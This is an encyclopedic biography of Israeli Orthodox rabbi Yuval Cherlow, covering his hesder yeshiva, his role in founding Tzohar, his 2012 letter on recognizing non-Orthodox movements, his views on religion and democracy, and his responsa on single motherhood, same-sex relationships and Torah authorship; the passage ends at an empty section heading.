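# Rabbi Yuval Cherlow: educator, co-founder of Tzohar and ethicist

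## How did Yuval Cherlow become a rabbi and the head of a yeshiva?

Yuval Cherlow, born in 1957, is an Israeli Orthodox rabbi who specializes in ethics. He helped found Tzohar, an organization of rabbis, to connect religious and secular Israelis, and he directs its Jewish-ethics department, the Tzohar Ethics Center. He has also served on several public ethics committees. For nearly three decades he headed a yeshiva, a school for the study of the Talmud and other religious texts. By early June 2026 he had announced that he was stepping down, as a former student reported in The Jewish Press' *The Rosh Yeshiva Who Taught Us How to Think*. Many short biographies still call him the school's head, but an undated author's note, Israel Hayom's *Rabbi Yuval Cherlow*, lists only Tzohar and the ethics center.

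### Religious Zionism, hesder and ordination

Cherlow belongs to Religious Zionism, the movement of Orthodox Jews who see religious value in the State of Israel and take part in its army and public life. Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) communities keep more distance from secular society and, for the most part, from Zionism. The two groups disagree sharply about military service. For decades Israel exempted full-time yeshiva students from the draft, and many Haredi rabbis hold that religious study should come before the army. Cherlow takes the opposite view. In *A Man Of Words And Actions*, a 2012 profile for the AMIT school network, Chabin quotes him as calling army service "the definition of religious Zionism."

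At a hesder (Hebrew for "arrangement") yeshiva, young Religious Zionist men divide the years after high school between religious study and army service. According to the journalist Abraham in *AMIT Orot Hesder Yeshiva Atkfar Batya*, students at Cherlow's school around 2015 studied for two years, served for at least 16 months and then studied for another 18 months. She added that service often lasted two and a half years because most of the students became officers or commanders. Regular soldiers at the time served 36 months, and members of Israel's parliament complained that the army took ten months or more to train a combat soldier who would soon leave. Cherlow rejected the complaint, saying that the army was very satisfied with hesder soldiers, that 85% of them served in combat units and that their record was exemplary, including in the reserves.

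Ordination certifies that a man knows enough halakha, Jewish religious law, to rule on it, and a hesder student does not receive it just by finishing the program. In Israel, candidates usually earn it by passing the examinations of the Chief Rabbinate, the state body that controls Jewish marriage and other official religious services. Cherlow did so, according to The Jewish Press' author's note, *Rabbi Yuval Cherlow*.

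He later criticized it at length in *תלמוד תורה בישיבות ההסדר* ("Torah Study in the Hesder Yeshivas"), a Hebrew essay from about 1998. The examinations, he wrote, mainly tested *Yoreh De'ah*, a section of the standard code of halakha, and the laws of the Sabbath, mourning and farming in the Land of Israel. But an Israeli rabbi, in his account, spends much of his time on troubled marriages, questions about the state and weddings, including those of secular couples, and nobody trained him for this work or taught him to give a five-minute talk. Cherlow also objected that a rabbi with this training would go on seeing himself as a man who issues rulings, although many Israelis had ties to Judaism that did not involve halakha.

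### Har Etzion and the first posts

Cherlow's parents emigrated from Massachusetts in 1949, and he grew up in Herzliya Pituach, on the coast north of Tel Aviv. He studied at Yeshivat Har Etzion, a large hesder yeshiva that opened in 1968 in the West Bank, south of Jerusalem. Nearly every biography lists only Har Etzion, but Kavvanah's *In His Image*, which introduces a long interview with him, also lists Merkaz Harav, the Jerusalem yeshiva founded by Rabbi Abraham Isaac Kook, the most influential thinker of Religious Zionism. A period there is plausible because Cherlow's first books drew on Kook's thought, but the claim rests on that one source. He served in the armored corps as a hesder student, became an officer, commanded a tank company in the reserves and retired as a major.

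Two rabbis, Yehuda Amital and Aharon Lichtenstein, led Har Etzion. Amital (1924–2010) came from Transylvania. The Nazis sent him to a labor camp in 1944 and murdered his parents, sister and brother at Auschwitz, according to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Harav Yehuda Amital zt"l*. He reached Palestine at the end of that year, resumed his studies in Jerusalem and joined the Haganah, the main Jewish militia before statehood. Ziegler and Mirsky (2022), in *Torah and Humanity in a Time of Rebirth*, name truth and "a bedrock humanity" as two values that guided him. He taught that a person who studies Torah and does not hear a cry for help is studying deficiently. (Torah means the five books of Moses and, more broadly, all Jewish religious learning.) Hacohen, in *Kol Yehuda*, places this saying at the front of a collection of Amital's teachings. Amital may also have started hesder, since Cherlow's essay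 mentions a dispute over whether the first hesder yeshiva was Kerem B'Yavneh or Yeshivat HaDarom, which Amital led.

Lichtenstein supplied the best-known defense of the idea in *זאת תורת ההסדר* ("This Is the Torah of Hesder"). He treated army service as a necessity and therefore a duty of the hour, and held that avoiding it comes close to desecrating God's name. He also classed it as an act of kindness to others, which Jewish tradition requires alongside study. Opponents' religious arguments included the claims that scholars need no physical protection and that they resemble the biblical tribe of Levi, which stood apart from ordinary life. Lichtenstein answered these one by one. He also acknowledged that combining study with service was difficult, and discussed the clash between two ways of life and the problem of dual loyalty.

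It is unclear how much of this Cherlow took from his teachers. His essay suggests that he read closely: he cites Lichtenstein's article as a leading statement of the hesder idea, along with a second one on the ideal Har Etzion student, and notes that some heads of yeshivas did not accept all the details of the second. He credits his inclusive values to his "open-minded" parents, who took him to concerts and operas, and he dates his turn to ethics to 1995. These explanations don't support tracing his work in ethics to Amital's "cry for help."

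After his ordination, Cherlow first served as rabbi of Tirat Tzvi, a religious kibbutz, and then taught at the hesder yeshiva in Hispin, on the Golan Heights, according to Torah in Motion, a Jewish education organization that has hosted his lectures. The biographies give no dates for either post, though the Golan yeshiva published his second book in 1997.

Cherlow also uses the Golan yeshiva as his main example in the 1998 essay, where he asks whether the hesder yeshivas, 28 of them by then, had created anything new. He compares them with the Lithuanian yeshivas of the 19th century, which devoted nearly the whole day to the Babylonian Talmud and aimed to produce a few great scholars. He found a real change in what counted as Torah study, which hesder yeshivas had widened to include the Bible and religious thought. First-year students on the Golan read the *Kuzari* (a medieval defense of Judaism),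 Maimonides' introduction to the Mishnah and two books by Kook, among other works. The students had changed too. They had finished high school and chosen the yeshiva freely, and they did not submit blindly to authority.

In other respects he thought the schools had only patched the old model. Every school gave the Talmud at least two-thirds of the curriculum. Classes covered only about twenty folios a term, although most students had fewer than four years of actual study. No school let students study less Talmud in order to specialize in Bible or Jewish thought. A student drawn to industry or university life usually felt that he belonged to "a lower league," as Cherlow put it, and heard contempt for people who took that path. Cherlow wanted yeshivas to say openly that they were raising both scholars and learned laypeople and to plan their teaching for both, an approach he later had the chance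 to try himself.

### The turning point of 1995

On November 4, 1995, a religious Jewish opponent of the peace process with the Palestinians shot and killed Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin. Cherlow was still living on the Golan. "I was enjoying my life," he recalled in an interview with United with Israel, a pro-Israel advocacy group. The murder convinced him that "something critical happened and that we should get involved."

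He says he then made three decisions. He moved to Petach Tikva, a city just east of Tel Aviv, to be "part of the core of Israeli society." He concluded that rabbinical work had to be connected with ethics, and studied, wrote and argued about the subject until he "became somewhat of an expert." He also became one of the five founders of Tzohar.

Cherlow gave this account some twenty years later, and it probably makes the sequence neater than it was. The yeshiva in Petach Tikva opened only in 1998. He also seems to have moved his work more than his home, at least in later years. Abraham reports that when the school relocated in 2013, Cherlow and his family came from Efrat, a West Bank settlement close to Har Etzion. Still, the main outline matches the record of his posts, since he worked in a kibbutz and a small Golan town before 1995 and then built his career in the cities around Tel Aviv.

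### From Petach Tikva to Tel Aviv

Cherlow founded the Petach Tikva yeshiva in 1998 with David Stav and Shai Piron, as Torah in Motion's *Speaker Profile Rabbi David Stav* records. Stav and Piron also helped found Tzohar, which Stav later chaired. Piron later became Israel's education minister.

Several hesder yeshivas are in isolated places, but Cherlow told Chabin that being inclusive meant first of all living in the center of Israel, "not an isolated hilltop." His yeshiva was in a residential district with religious, traditional and secular neighbors. It shared its building with a high school and a program for more than 100 children with developmental disabilities, and several yeshiva students tutored the high-school pupils. Cherlow said he accepted students of varying intellectual levels. He wanted them to connect their studies with whatever careers they chose, and took pride in graduates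 who had joined the civil service.

He also described the school as strict in religious observance while accepting democracy and the law. This was also a political position among hesder yeshivas, because some of them taught soldiers to refuse orders to evacuate West Bank settlements or outposts. AMIT's director-general, Amnon Eldar, told Chabin that his network was different.

The yeshiva joined AMIT at the beginning of 2012. Cherlow's mother had been active in the organization all her life, and he had sat on its spiritual leadership committee for nine years. He also cited practical reasons for joining, saying that AMIT's high schools offered a pool of future students and that its central administration would let the yeshiva spend "almost 100 percent" of its resources on teaching.

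In 2013 the yeshiva moved from Petach Tikva to AMIT's Kfar Batya campus in Ra'anana, north of Tel Aviv. Cherlow told Abraham that the purpose was "to solve the problem of low registration." He had anticipated this problem in the 1998 essay, where he calculated that about 2,000 graduates of yeshiva high schools a year were choosing among 28 hesder yeshivas, and new ones were still opening. One-year academies that prepare religious men for the army were also drawing some of these graduates away.

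When the yeshiva moved to its new campus, it also got a new staff and a new curriculum. Tamir Granot, then in his forties, became joint head with Cherlow, who called the partnership a *shidduch*, or marriage match. Cherlow described himself as the more rational of the two, concerned with ethics and Jewish identity, and said Granot worked on the student's relationship with God. Students who returned from the army could now major in Talmud, Jewish philosophy or Torah studies, a kind of specialization Cherlow had found nowhere in 1998. About half of them chose Talmud, and almost a third chose philosophy, which they studied for half of every day.

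By around 2015 the yeshiva had 45 first-year students and 40 who had completed their service, "double what we expected," in Cherlow's words. An undated AMIT page gives a total of 131. The figures are compatible, since the first count leaves out second-year students and those in the army. Some general reference works put enrollment at about 200 students, a quarter of them in the army, but AMIT's figure is safer to use.

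The school in Ra'anana took the name Orot Shaul, which has caused some confusion about its age. Kavvanah dates Orot Shaul to 2013 and calls it a successor to the Petach Tikva yeshiva. AMIT counts it as one institution founded in 1998, which fits the continuity of its leadership. The yeshiva later moved again, to Tel Aviv, and Itamar Eldar, who had taught in Ra'anana, became a third head. The date of this move is unclear. A biographical note from January 2022 describes Cherlow as head of a yeshiva in Tel Aviv, but Bar-Ilan University's *Rabbi Yuval Cherlow*, a staff page for the religious-studies program where he also teaches, still listed it in Ra'anana in June 2023.

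Kavvanah reports that around 2016 a senior Talmud teacher at an elite Jerusalem high school said nearly all the students there were planning on one of three hesder programs. Students chose the yeshiva in Yerucham for intense learning, Tekoa for spirituality and Cherlow's for modern Orthodoxy. This is one teacher's impression, and the former student writing in The Jewish Press remembers Cherlow's school as broader than modern Orthodox. Its teachers drew on Hasidism, the analytical Talmud study of the Lithuanian tradition, practical halakha and academic methods of reading texts, and the school did not try to settle which approach was correct. When students brought Cherlow a question, he would sketch the sources, explain the values behind them and then leave the students to continue thinking on their own.

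According to the same writer, an open admirer, Cherlow gave an unusual reason when he announced his departure: he no longer felt that he was growing as he wished. New heads were to take over, and Cherlow planned to spend part of the coming year in North America. He hoped to keep teaching at the yeshiva afterward, but only if his successors wanted him there.

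## Why did he help found Tzohar, and what has he argued in Israel's public debates?

Tzohar, whose name means a small window, grew out of a crisis inside Religious Zionism. Rabin's assassin, Yigal Amir, was educated in the movement's schools, and critics blamed many of its rabbis and politicians for how they had spoken about the prime minister before the murder. The founders wanted to repair relations between religious and secular Israelis, according to Gross (2026) in *In Israel's roiling debate over religion and state, Tzohar grows*. Cherlow was also worried about his own camp, where he believed an anti-intellectual and anti-modern extremism had taken hold. Herber (2013) heard him say so to a group of visiting rabbis and reported it in *Can Israel's Chief Rabbinate Be Saved?*. Cherlow told United with Israel that one of his main difficulties was convincing colleagues that they had to talk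 with society at large, and that this meant listening to it.

Cherlow speaks of five founders, but Gross names six rabbis: Cherlow, Stav, Piron, Elisha Aviner, Raffi Feurstein and Tzachi Lehman. Neither explains the difference. Gross's list is safer to use because it gives names.

### Weddings and kosher food

At first Tzohar mainly tried to make the Chief Rabbinate easier to deal with. Israel has no civil marriage, so a secular Jewish couple who want to marry there need a rabbi and the Rabbinate's approval, and the paperwork is often a struggle. The Jewish Press (2012) described a common complaint that Haredi officials increasingly ran the Rabbinate although Haredi Jews seldom used its services, and that the secular and modern Orthodox Israelis who did use them faced officials far more conservative than themselves. Tzohar's rabbis offered these couples a friendlier Orthodox wedding. A bill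 known as the "Tzohar law" would have let couples choose their rabbi, perhaps a friendlier one, but he would still have had to be Orthodox.

The Rabbinate and the religious affairs ministry did not welcome the help. The minister, Yaakov Margi, at one point decided to stop Tzohar's rabbis from conducting weddings, but then reached an agreement with them. In an interview in The Yeshiva World's *Rabbanut's Director of Chupah & Kedushin Explains What's Wrong With Tzohar*, the head of the Rabbinate's marriage division said he knew of no such agreement and could not see what basis it could have.

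In 2011 Tzohar campaigned in Israel and abroad for formal authority to conduct weddings. Stav warned that without it, Israelis would choose Reform ceremonies or civil marriage in Cyprus, and that they and their descendants would be lost to the Jewish people. In *The Next Chief Rabbi?*, Regev (2013) objected that Tzohar left this argument out when it asked non-Orthodox leaders in the United States for support. Regev is a Reform rabbi who heads Hiddush, a group that campaigns for religious freedom in Israel. He praised much of Tzohar's work but thought it offered a kinder version of the same Orthodox monopoly.

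Tzohar challenged the Rabbinate more directly in 2018, when it began certifying restaurants and other businesses as kosher, a field the Rabbinate had controlled. Business owners had long complained that the monopoly was a burden, and many people doubted that it guaranteed kosher food. The following year, a group of rabbis published a letter against Tzohar. Israel Hayom's *Rabbis warn modern Orthodox group crossing red lines* (2019) reported the letter and Tzohar's reply. In its own defense, Tzohar claimed that many of the signatories had never conducted a wedding for it and that others had left more than ten years earlier. It also claimed that most Israeli rabbis did not themselves trust the state's kosher system, and that hundreds of businesses that used to open on the Sabbath and sell non-kosher food had joined its system and stopped doing both.

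By July 2026 Tzohar had made further progress with its certification and started a weekly magazine in English, according to Gross. Religious Zionists, about 15% of Israel's Jews, have split into a moderate wing and a hard-line one that is more nationalist and stricter on social questions. Three parties in the governing coalition represent the hard-liners. The moderates have no party of their own, and Tzohar is their main organization in civil life.

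Stav played a larger part than Cherlow in most of this institutional history. Stav, the rabbi of the town of Shoham, has chaired Tzohar since 2009. He led its arguments with the Rabbinate over weddings and ran unsuccessfully for Ashkenazi chief rabbi in 2013. (Israel has one chief rabbi for Ashkenazi Jews, whose families come mostly from Europe, and one for Sephardic Jews, who in Israel include most families from the Middle East and North Africa.) Cherlow was a founder of Tzohar and for years one of its leaders, and he now runs its ethics center. He has also taken positions that Tzohar would not accept.

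### The letter of December 2012

The best-known case began with Cherlow's trip to the United States, where many Jews belong to the Reform and Conservative movements. These movements interpret halakha more freely than the Orthodox do or don't treat it as binding. (In Israel the Conservative movement is called Masorti.) Cherlow came home alarmed and wrote a letter to his students, which the yeshiva put on its website. In a passage that Ynetnews quoted, he estimated that about half of the students in the United States with some link to Judaism did not have two Jewish parents.

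He was equally worried about what these Jews thought of Israel. In the letter, which Haaretz publicized on December 11 (Ettinger, 2012), he gave two reasons for their distance. The first was Israel's conduct, namely "the occupation, the racism, the control of another people by force." The second was that they felt unwanted, because the state did not recognize their movements, conversions or prayers. Cherlow wrote that by ignoring all this, "we are committing suicide."

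In the letter, Cherlow offered separate ideas for rabbis and for the state. He suggested that rabbis treat the period as an emergency. An old principle, based on Psalm 119:126 ("It is time for thee, Lord, to work"), allows them to bend or even break particular rules to protect the Torah as a whole. Cherlow said he had never used it before in his halakhic writing, but now he wanted rabbis to consider it in cases such as driving to a Conservative synagogue on the Sabbath, accepting converts, and counting Reform Jews toward the quorum for public prayer.

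He thought the state could go further, because its policy did not have to follow halakha. He made a case, quoted in Sharon's Jerusalem Post report on the letter, for "the state (not Halacha!)" to recognize the different movements and their conversions, or at least to fund them in proportion to their size. The Orthodox would then compete with the other movements in a free market, and he was confident that "the truth will prevail and does not need the power of the state."

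The state had already moved slightly in this direction earlier in 2012, when it agreed to pay non-Orthodox rabbis in small towns and communities. The Sephardi chief rabbi, Shlomo Amar, had accused such rabbis of "poisoning the well of holiness."

Within hours, according to the Ynetnews columnist Bambi Sheleg, Cherlow had to publish a second article to defend himself against the charge that he recognized Reform conversions. JTA's *National religious rabbi leader calls for recognition of non-Orthodox streams* (2012) made clear that he meant a change in state policy, not in Jewish law. But Tzohar announced that it "opposes any official recognition of Reform Judaism by the State of Israel." Katz (2012), in the press digest *Religion and State in Israel*, quotes another, stranger sentence from the statement, which described the letter as part of an internal discussion at the yeshiva that "does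 not necessarily reflect Cherlow's views."

Cherlow replied that people had reacted to a headline. "I did not call for a complete recognition of Reform," he wrote in an email to The Jewish Standard, a New Jersey newspaper, which ran it in *Israeli rabbi clarifies position*. "I oppose that." He said he had asked Israelis to reconsider how a person who did not share his commitment to halakha could still identify with the state. He expected his colleagues at Tzohar to read the original. He said halakha did not need to change, since it already left "a wide enough space" to work in.

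His complaint about the headline is partly fair. The letter listed several options, including recognition, which would extend to conversions, and a declaration by Israel that the question was not on its agenda. Haaretz's headline presented recognition as a demand. But he had argued for recognition with some force, so his email reads like a retreat. His remark about halakha is easier to reconcile with the letter, because the emergency principle is part of halakha.

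Two months later he gave Herber's group, who were not Orthodox, a version that sounds more settled. He valued the Reform and Conservative movements in America as a barrier to assimilation, but he did not want Israel to recognize them officially because he did not think assimilation was a problem there. In practice he had always kept his distance from both movements. He avoided sharing platforms with their speakers, and he told The Jewish Standard that he met Reform rabbis only occasionally and only abroad.

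The harshest attack came from a Haredi critic, Dov Halbertal, who said that Cherlow and his associates "are themselves Reform" and more dangerous than actual Reform. Masser (2012) quotes the remark from Haaretz's second report in *An Ultra Orthodox Overreaction*. Rabbi Yehoshua Shapira, the head of the hesder yeshiva in Ramat Gan, made his "neo-Reform" remark in a separate dispute, though biographies often present it as part of this one and say that he called Cherlow a "neo-Reform" rabbi. Ettinger dates the remark to 2009 and says that it referred to Cherlow only by implication, over a ruling about single women and pregnancy.

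Reform leaders mostly welcomed the letter. Gilad Kariv, who ran the movement in Israel, told Haaretz that it offered "an opening for hope." Eric Yoffie, a former president of the American movement, said that Reform Jews wanted equal treatment from the government and did not need the Orthodox to accept them under halakha, so Cherlow's distinction suited them. Yizhar Hess, the head of the Masorti movement in Israel, was more doubtful and suggested that Cherlow did not represent mainstream Religious Zionism. Tzohar's statement supports this, since even the moderates would not follow Cherlow. Hess also did not want a gentler Orthodox rabbinate, and told Jewish Journal, "Each [movement] has its own identity."

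The columnist Shmuel Rosner agreed with Cherlow's position but not with his reasons. In Jewish Journal's *Why Orthodox Rabbi Cherlow wants Israel to be more welcoming*, he disputed the letter's assumption that American Jews were drifting away from Israel. He argued that if Cherlow learned they were not, he would have no reason left to support recognition. Rosner suspected, though he admitted it was a guess, that Cherlow really wanted the change because Israel's arrangements were bad for both the state and religion.

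### How he reasons about religion and the state

Rosner's guess was a good one, since Cherlow had made almost exactly that argument a year earlier in *“Jewish” and “Democratic”*, an essay on the website of the Institute for Jewish Ideas and Ideals. The essay began as a talk to a congress of Jewish lawyers at the Dead Sea (Cherlow 2011, publication note).

The essay starts from a contradiction that Cherlow thinks nobody can remove. Religious Jews hold that authority comes from God, while democrats hold that it comes from the people, and each side has its own list of things that no majority may change. Some rabbis try to resolve this by pointing out that Jewish sources respect majority rule. Cherlow responds by asking whether, if religious Jews became the majority in Israel, halakha would let the secular minority drive on the Sabbath or publish harsh attacks on the Torah. He knew of no halakhic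 discussion of the question. He is just as unhappy with a view often attributed to Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, that the state should adopt only those Jewish values that fit democracy, because this would leave Judaism as "window dressing."

Cherlow cannot resolve the conflict between halakha and democracy, so he looks for ways to reduce it. He argues that rabbis should admit how much human judgment goes into halakha and stop presenting every ruling as God's last word. Supporters of democracy already accept that some values bind even a majority, he reasons, so they could make room for a nation's religious values too. He also finds common ground in the content of the two traditions. Although halakha is framed in terms of duties and democracy in terms of rights, a duty not to slander people protects much the same thing as a right to a good name. He says the remaining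 conflict requires practical arrangements and restraint on both sides.

He also gives religious Jews self-interested reasons not to impose religion by law. He argues that secular couples already find ways around the marriage laws, that rabbis who work for the state answer to its courts, and that religion becomes unpopular when it depends on legislation. He notes that Israelis keep the Passover Seder, Yom Kippur and circumcision without being legally required to. He doubts whether a commandment has religious meaning when a person keeps it because a secular law requires it.

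In an older essay, *Is Compromise Possible in Matters Between Man and God?* (Jewish Political Studies Review, 2000), Cherlow takes up the harder question of whether a believer may compromise at all. Halakha prefers compromise in disputes over money, but it is less obvious how anyone could compromise on a commandment. If nobody can, he writes in the abstract, conflicts over religion will last forever. From the biblical story of Aaron, who was in charge when the Israelites demanded a golden calf, he draws several ways to settle a religious conflict without giving up the principle. He allows them only under restrictive conditions.

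### Marriage and the Chief Rabbinate

He takes the same approach to marriage. In 2010 he told Kol Hamevaser, a student magazine at Yeshiva University in New York, that all Jews should marry according to halakha. But if the Chief Rabbinate refuses to marry a couple, he thinks the state should have some other way to recognize them under secular law. Regev and other campaigners for religious freedom go much further and seek civil marriage for anyone who wants it. Under Cherlow's plan, a secular couple whom the Rabbinate is willing to marry would still have to be married by a rabbi.

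He has been reluctant to give up on the Rabbinate. Turkel's *Rav Yuval Cherlo on the Rabbi Riskin controversy* contains a listener's summary of a long talk he gave about it around 2015. Cherlow thought the institution was slowly losing all its power. Most secular Jews had little interest in it, and Haredi Jews wanted to control it but did not respect it. Only Religious Zionists might still care. He expected that before long, only a minority of Israeli couples living together would have married through the Rabbinate.

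He thought Israel could either dissolve the Rabbinate or make it more inclusive, and he preferred the second. Dissolving it, by law or by letting it fade, would lead to something like the American separation of religion and state. Many Israelis are traditional but not strictly observant, and they marry through the Rabbinate because that is what people do. He expected many of them to choose something else if it lost its monopoly. That expectation is in tension with the 2012 letter, in which he was confident that Orthodoxy would win in a free market.

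His loyalty had limits, though. The Rabbinate was then considering whether to extend the term of Shlomo Riskin, the liberal Orthodox rabbi of Efrat, who had turned 75. Cherlow said that no town rabbi had ever had to attend a formal hearing for an extension before. He said that he disagreed with Riskin on many things, but that he would oppose the whole establishment if the Rabbinate started to declare Orthodox positions illegitimate.

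Cherlow has also commented on how politicians choose the chief rabbis. Shas, a Sephardic Haredi party, and the Religious Zionism party agreed to support a Religious Zionist candidate for the Ashkenazi post and a Shas candidate for the Sephardic one. Cherlow told Israel National News that Religious Zionists should also try to appoint Sephardic rabbis from their own movement, since a significant part of it is Sephardic. But he saw "no point in banging your head against the wall" if the politics made this impossible.

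### Protest and public order

In the summer of 2011, large numbers of Israelis protested against the cost of housing and living. Cherlow joined them, apparently after some hesitation, since Haaretz asked in the headline of an interview that August what had made him change his mind. His essay from the same year helps explain why a rabbi would get involved. In it, he complains that Israelis who talk about a "Jewish" state think only of marriage, kosher food and the Sabbath, when the biblical prophets cared above all about how a society treats its weakest members.

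He has been more cautious about protest that breaks the law. Many Religious Zionists saw Israel's 2005 withdrawal from Gaza and evacuation of its settlements there as a betrayal, and they argued about how far resistance could go. Cherlow opposed civil disobedience, a position he also took later at his yeshiva.

According to an undated Israel National News item, Cherlow supports the death penalty for members of the Nukhba, the Hamas force that led the October 7, 2023 attack, but not for all terrorists.

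## How does he answer religious questions, and what do his books argue?

Alongside his public arguments, Cherlow has spent much of his career answering individuals' questions. A responsum (plural responsa) is a rabbi's written answer to a question of religious law or conduct. Rabbis have written them for more than a thousand years, usually to another rabbi or to someone from a community they knew, and mostly scholars read those collected in books. Online, a rabbi often doesn't know who is asking. People can ask anonymously about things they would be too embarrassed to raise with a local rabbi, but the rabbi answering them cannot easily check their story or ask for details. People in quite different circumstances can also read the posted answer and apply it to themselves.

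In his recorded lecture *The Internet's Rabbi* (YUTorah, 2025), Rabbi Roy Feldman treats Cherlow as a pioneer of this kind of answer. By one count, Cherlow has answered more than 30,000 questions since 2001 through Moreshet, an Israeli website about Judaism. He also answered questions on a second site, Kipa. At the time of the ruling on single women described below, he estimated that he had had about 15,000 exchanges on the two sites about marriage, family and fertility. Most of these were too intimate to publish, so the public archive contains only part of his work. His yeshiva's website carried some longer answers.

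Some of this material became books. The title of *Reshut HaTzibbur* ("The Public Domain") contains a pun, since *reshut* includes *shut*, the usual Hebrew abbreviation for responsa. Feldman uses the book to show how Cherlow combined close legal analysis with a concern for holding Israeli society together. Around 2016, Cherlow told Kavvanah that he had recently published a collection of short online answers on ethics.

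Cherlow explained part of his method in a 2020 Hebrew article, which argues that many disputes between rabbis start when each decides which laws bear on the case. One such dispute arose in the 1980s, after a cinema in Petach Tikva began opening on Friday nights, after the start of the Sabbath. Religious residents held large protests, which led to more Sabbath-breaking by counter-demonstrators, security forces and reporters. A rabbi named Malka concluded that the duty to rebuke sinners did not require such protests, so nothing justified the violations. Rabbi Yosef Shalom Elyashiv, a leading Haredi authority, replied that the duty to rebuke was irrelevant, because the protesters were trying to stop Sabbath-breaking from spreading. Cherlow's own rulings are open to the same kind of dispute. He has given weight to the suffering of childless women in one ruling and to world hunger in another,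 but has excluded considerations that his critics thought essential.

### Single women who want a child

A 36-year-old woman who had been trying to marry for more than fifteen years asked Cherlow whether she could have a child without a husband. In *Single Women Who Want to Have a Baby*, he began his answer with the ideal of a complete Jewish family, which he finds in Genesis 2:24 and which consists of living with a partner, marriage and children. He concluded that a woman must therefore make every effort to marry first and be willing to accept a husband with faults.

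Rabbis disagree about what she may do if this fails. Some hold that her wish for a child cannot outweigh the holiness of the family or the benefit to a child of having two parents. They also fear that younger women would follow her example until birth outside marriage became normal. Others find no clear prohibition. They cite Rachel, who tells Jacob in Genesis that without children she is as good as dead, and the Midrash (ancient rabbinic commentary on the Bible), which criticizes Jacob for answering her harshly. They also argue that having children is a basic part of human life and older than the Torah's laws. Cherlow makes a similar point in another essay on the Institute for Jewish Ideas and Ideals website, observing that the Torah starts with creation and the Ten Commandments come much later.

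He leaned toward permission, with conditions. The woman had to be about 37, an age he took from medical research on declining fertility, and unmarried through no fault of her own. Even after becoming pregnant, she should keep trying to marry. He preferred artificial insemination to in vitro fertilization, because the latter requires invasive treatment without a medical reason.

Cherlow thought the best donor was an identified Jewish man who would recognize the child as his own. The donor and the mother could agree on anything from no obligations for him to full shared care. An anonymous donor had to be non-Jewish, because the child of an anonymous Jewish donor might unknowingly marry a relative and would have uncertain parentage, which can restrict whom a person may marry under halakha.

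Cherlow had also listed sexual relations as a possible method, though he called them a direct violation of Jewish holiness and ranked them last. In a second responsum, he explicitly ruled them out under all circumstances.

Cherlow wrote this second answer because the first had caused an uproar. He stressed that Tzohar had no common position on the question and that some colleagues there disagreed with him. He also said that none of his rabbinic critics had claimed that halakha forbids such a pregnancy in principle. As support, he cited a radio interview in which Chief Rabbi Amar said that a woman in such an extraordinary situation should consult a knowledgeable authority. This is thin evidence, and Cherlow added that Amar had not endorsed his ruling.

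Some critics objected to single women having children because of the child's welfare. Cherlow agreed that a child is better off with a father and a mother, but he didn't think this settled the question. If it did, he reasoned, every couple would need a permit to have children, and a child could sue parents for living amid Tel Aviv's pollution or the dangers of Hebron. He added that halakha almost never limits parents on these grounds, so rabbis should not use the argument only where it suits them. He also noted that rabbis who urged married women to do everything possible to conceive called single women selfish for wanting the same thing.

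Others suggested ways around the problem, including a fictitious one-day marriage, which Cherlow rejected because he thought halakha should rarely resort to fictions. He also warned against presenting frozen eggs as a solution, putting the chance of pregnancy at 2–4% per egg. That figure reflects the technology of the time, when flash freezing was still experimental.

The objection he found weightiest was the "slippery slope": women who knew about the permission would try less hard to marry, and the age limit would not hold. He doubted that many women would choose to raise a child alone, relying on the Bible, the Talmud and his experience as a counselor, but he gave no figures. He also objected in principle that a ban on these grounds harms one woman in order to stop another from sliding down the slope, which is why the sages limited such preventive bans. And he thought a ban would do too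 much harm, given how seriously halakha takes the suffering of childless women. He wrote that anyone who wanted to prohibit the pregnancy therefore had to prove the danger, and that nobody had done so.

According to Cherlow, most of the responses were about whether he should have published the answer. He replied that a rabbi should say in public what he thinks in private. He pointed out that the Torah sets out the law of divorce openly, though by his critics' logic it should have told unhappy couples to see a rabbi. He also believed that rabbis could no longer guide people by controlling information and had to persuade people who were free to choose, many of whom already saw halakha as unfair. But his colleagues had shaken his confidence, and he promised to get a second opinion before publishing on such matters again.

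It is not entirely clear whether he stood by the ruling. Rabbi Menachem Burstein, who heads the fertility organization Puah, claimed that Cherlow had promised to withdraw it if his teacher Lichtenstein told him to, and had then done so. In Ynet's *Rabbi Burstein*, Cherlow would neither confirm nor deny this. But according to The Forward's *Single Orthodox Women in Israel Choose Motherhood Thanks to IVF*, he also became an adviser to KayamaMoms, a group for single Orthodox mothers, which is hard to reconcile with a full withdrawal. In The Forward's *Q&A*, Dina Pinner of KayamaMoms said he advised women to wait until about 34 and make "a gallant effort" to marry first. If she reported his advice correctly, the age limit moved down, as his critics had predicted.

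### Gay religious people

Cherlow has spoken with empathy about the difficulties gay religious people face and has asked Orthodox communities to treat them with compassion. He still holds that halakha prohibits same-sex relationships.

The second responsum on single women helps explain how he can hold both views, although it does not deal with homosexuality. He writes that where halakha leaves room for compassion, a rabbi must use it with all his might. Where it does not, the rabbi should state the prohibition without apology and admit that some people suffer because of it. One of his examples is a *kohen*, a man of priestly descent, who wants to marry a divorced woman, which halakha forbids. Cherlow permitted the single woman's pregnancy because he had found no prohibition against it, but he believes halakha does prohibit same-sex relationships.

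### Did Moses write the whole Torah?

Traditional Jewish belief holds that God gave the Torah to Moses, who wrote it down. A yeshiva student asked Cherlow whether a believer could think that parts of it were written later. Medieval commentators, including Abraham ibn Ezra and Judah he-Hasid, had already attributed some verses to later writers. Cherlow permitted an English translation of the exchange and slightly expanded his answer for it (Cherlow, 2013, *Authorship of the Torah*).

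The scholar Marc Shapiro summarized the Hebrew original in *Torah mi-Sinai and More* on the Seforim Blog. Cherlow did not reject the medieval view. He said that the Torah's authority depends on God having given it, not on who wrote down a particular verse, and that believing a few verses were written later is not heresy in itself.

In *Humility, Skepticism, and Defining the Boundaries of Faith*, Cherlow (2022) returned to the subject and also addressed modern biblical criticism. He advised believers not to be too alarmed by it, because he doubts that scholars' tools are good enough to determine how a text was written thousands of years ago. He also asked them to examine what their faith requires. His own minimum is that divine revelation took place and that Moses received the Torah at Sinai and passed it on to Joshua. Everything else, he wrote, "may be left unresolved."

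The later essay seems to allow for more late verses than the first answer did. Ibn Ezra's precedent covers only a few verses, whereas Cherlow's minimum sets no limit on how many could be late. But he added that the question of which parts come from Moses remains very important, even for someone who accepts that minimum.

### Meat from a "cloned pig"

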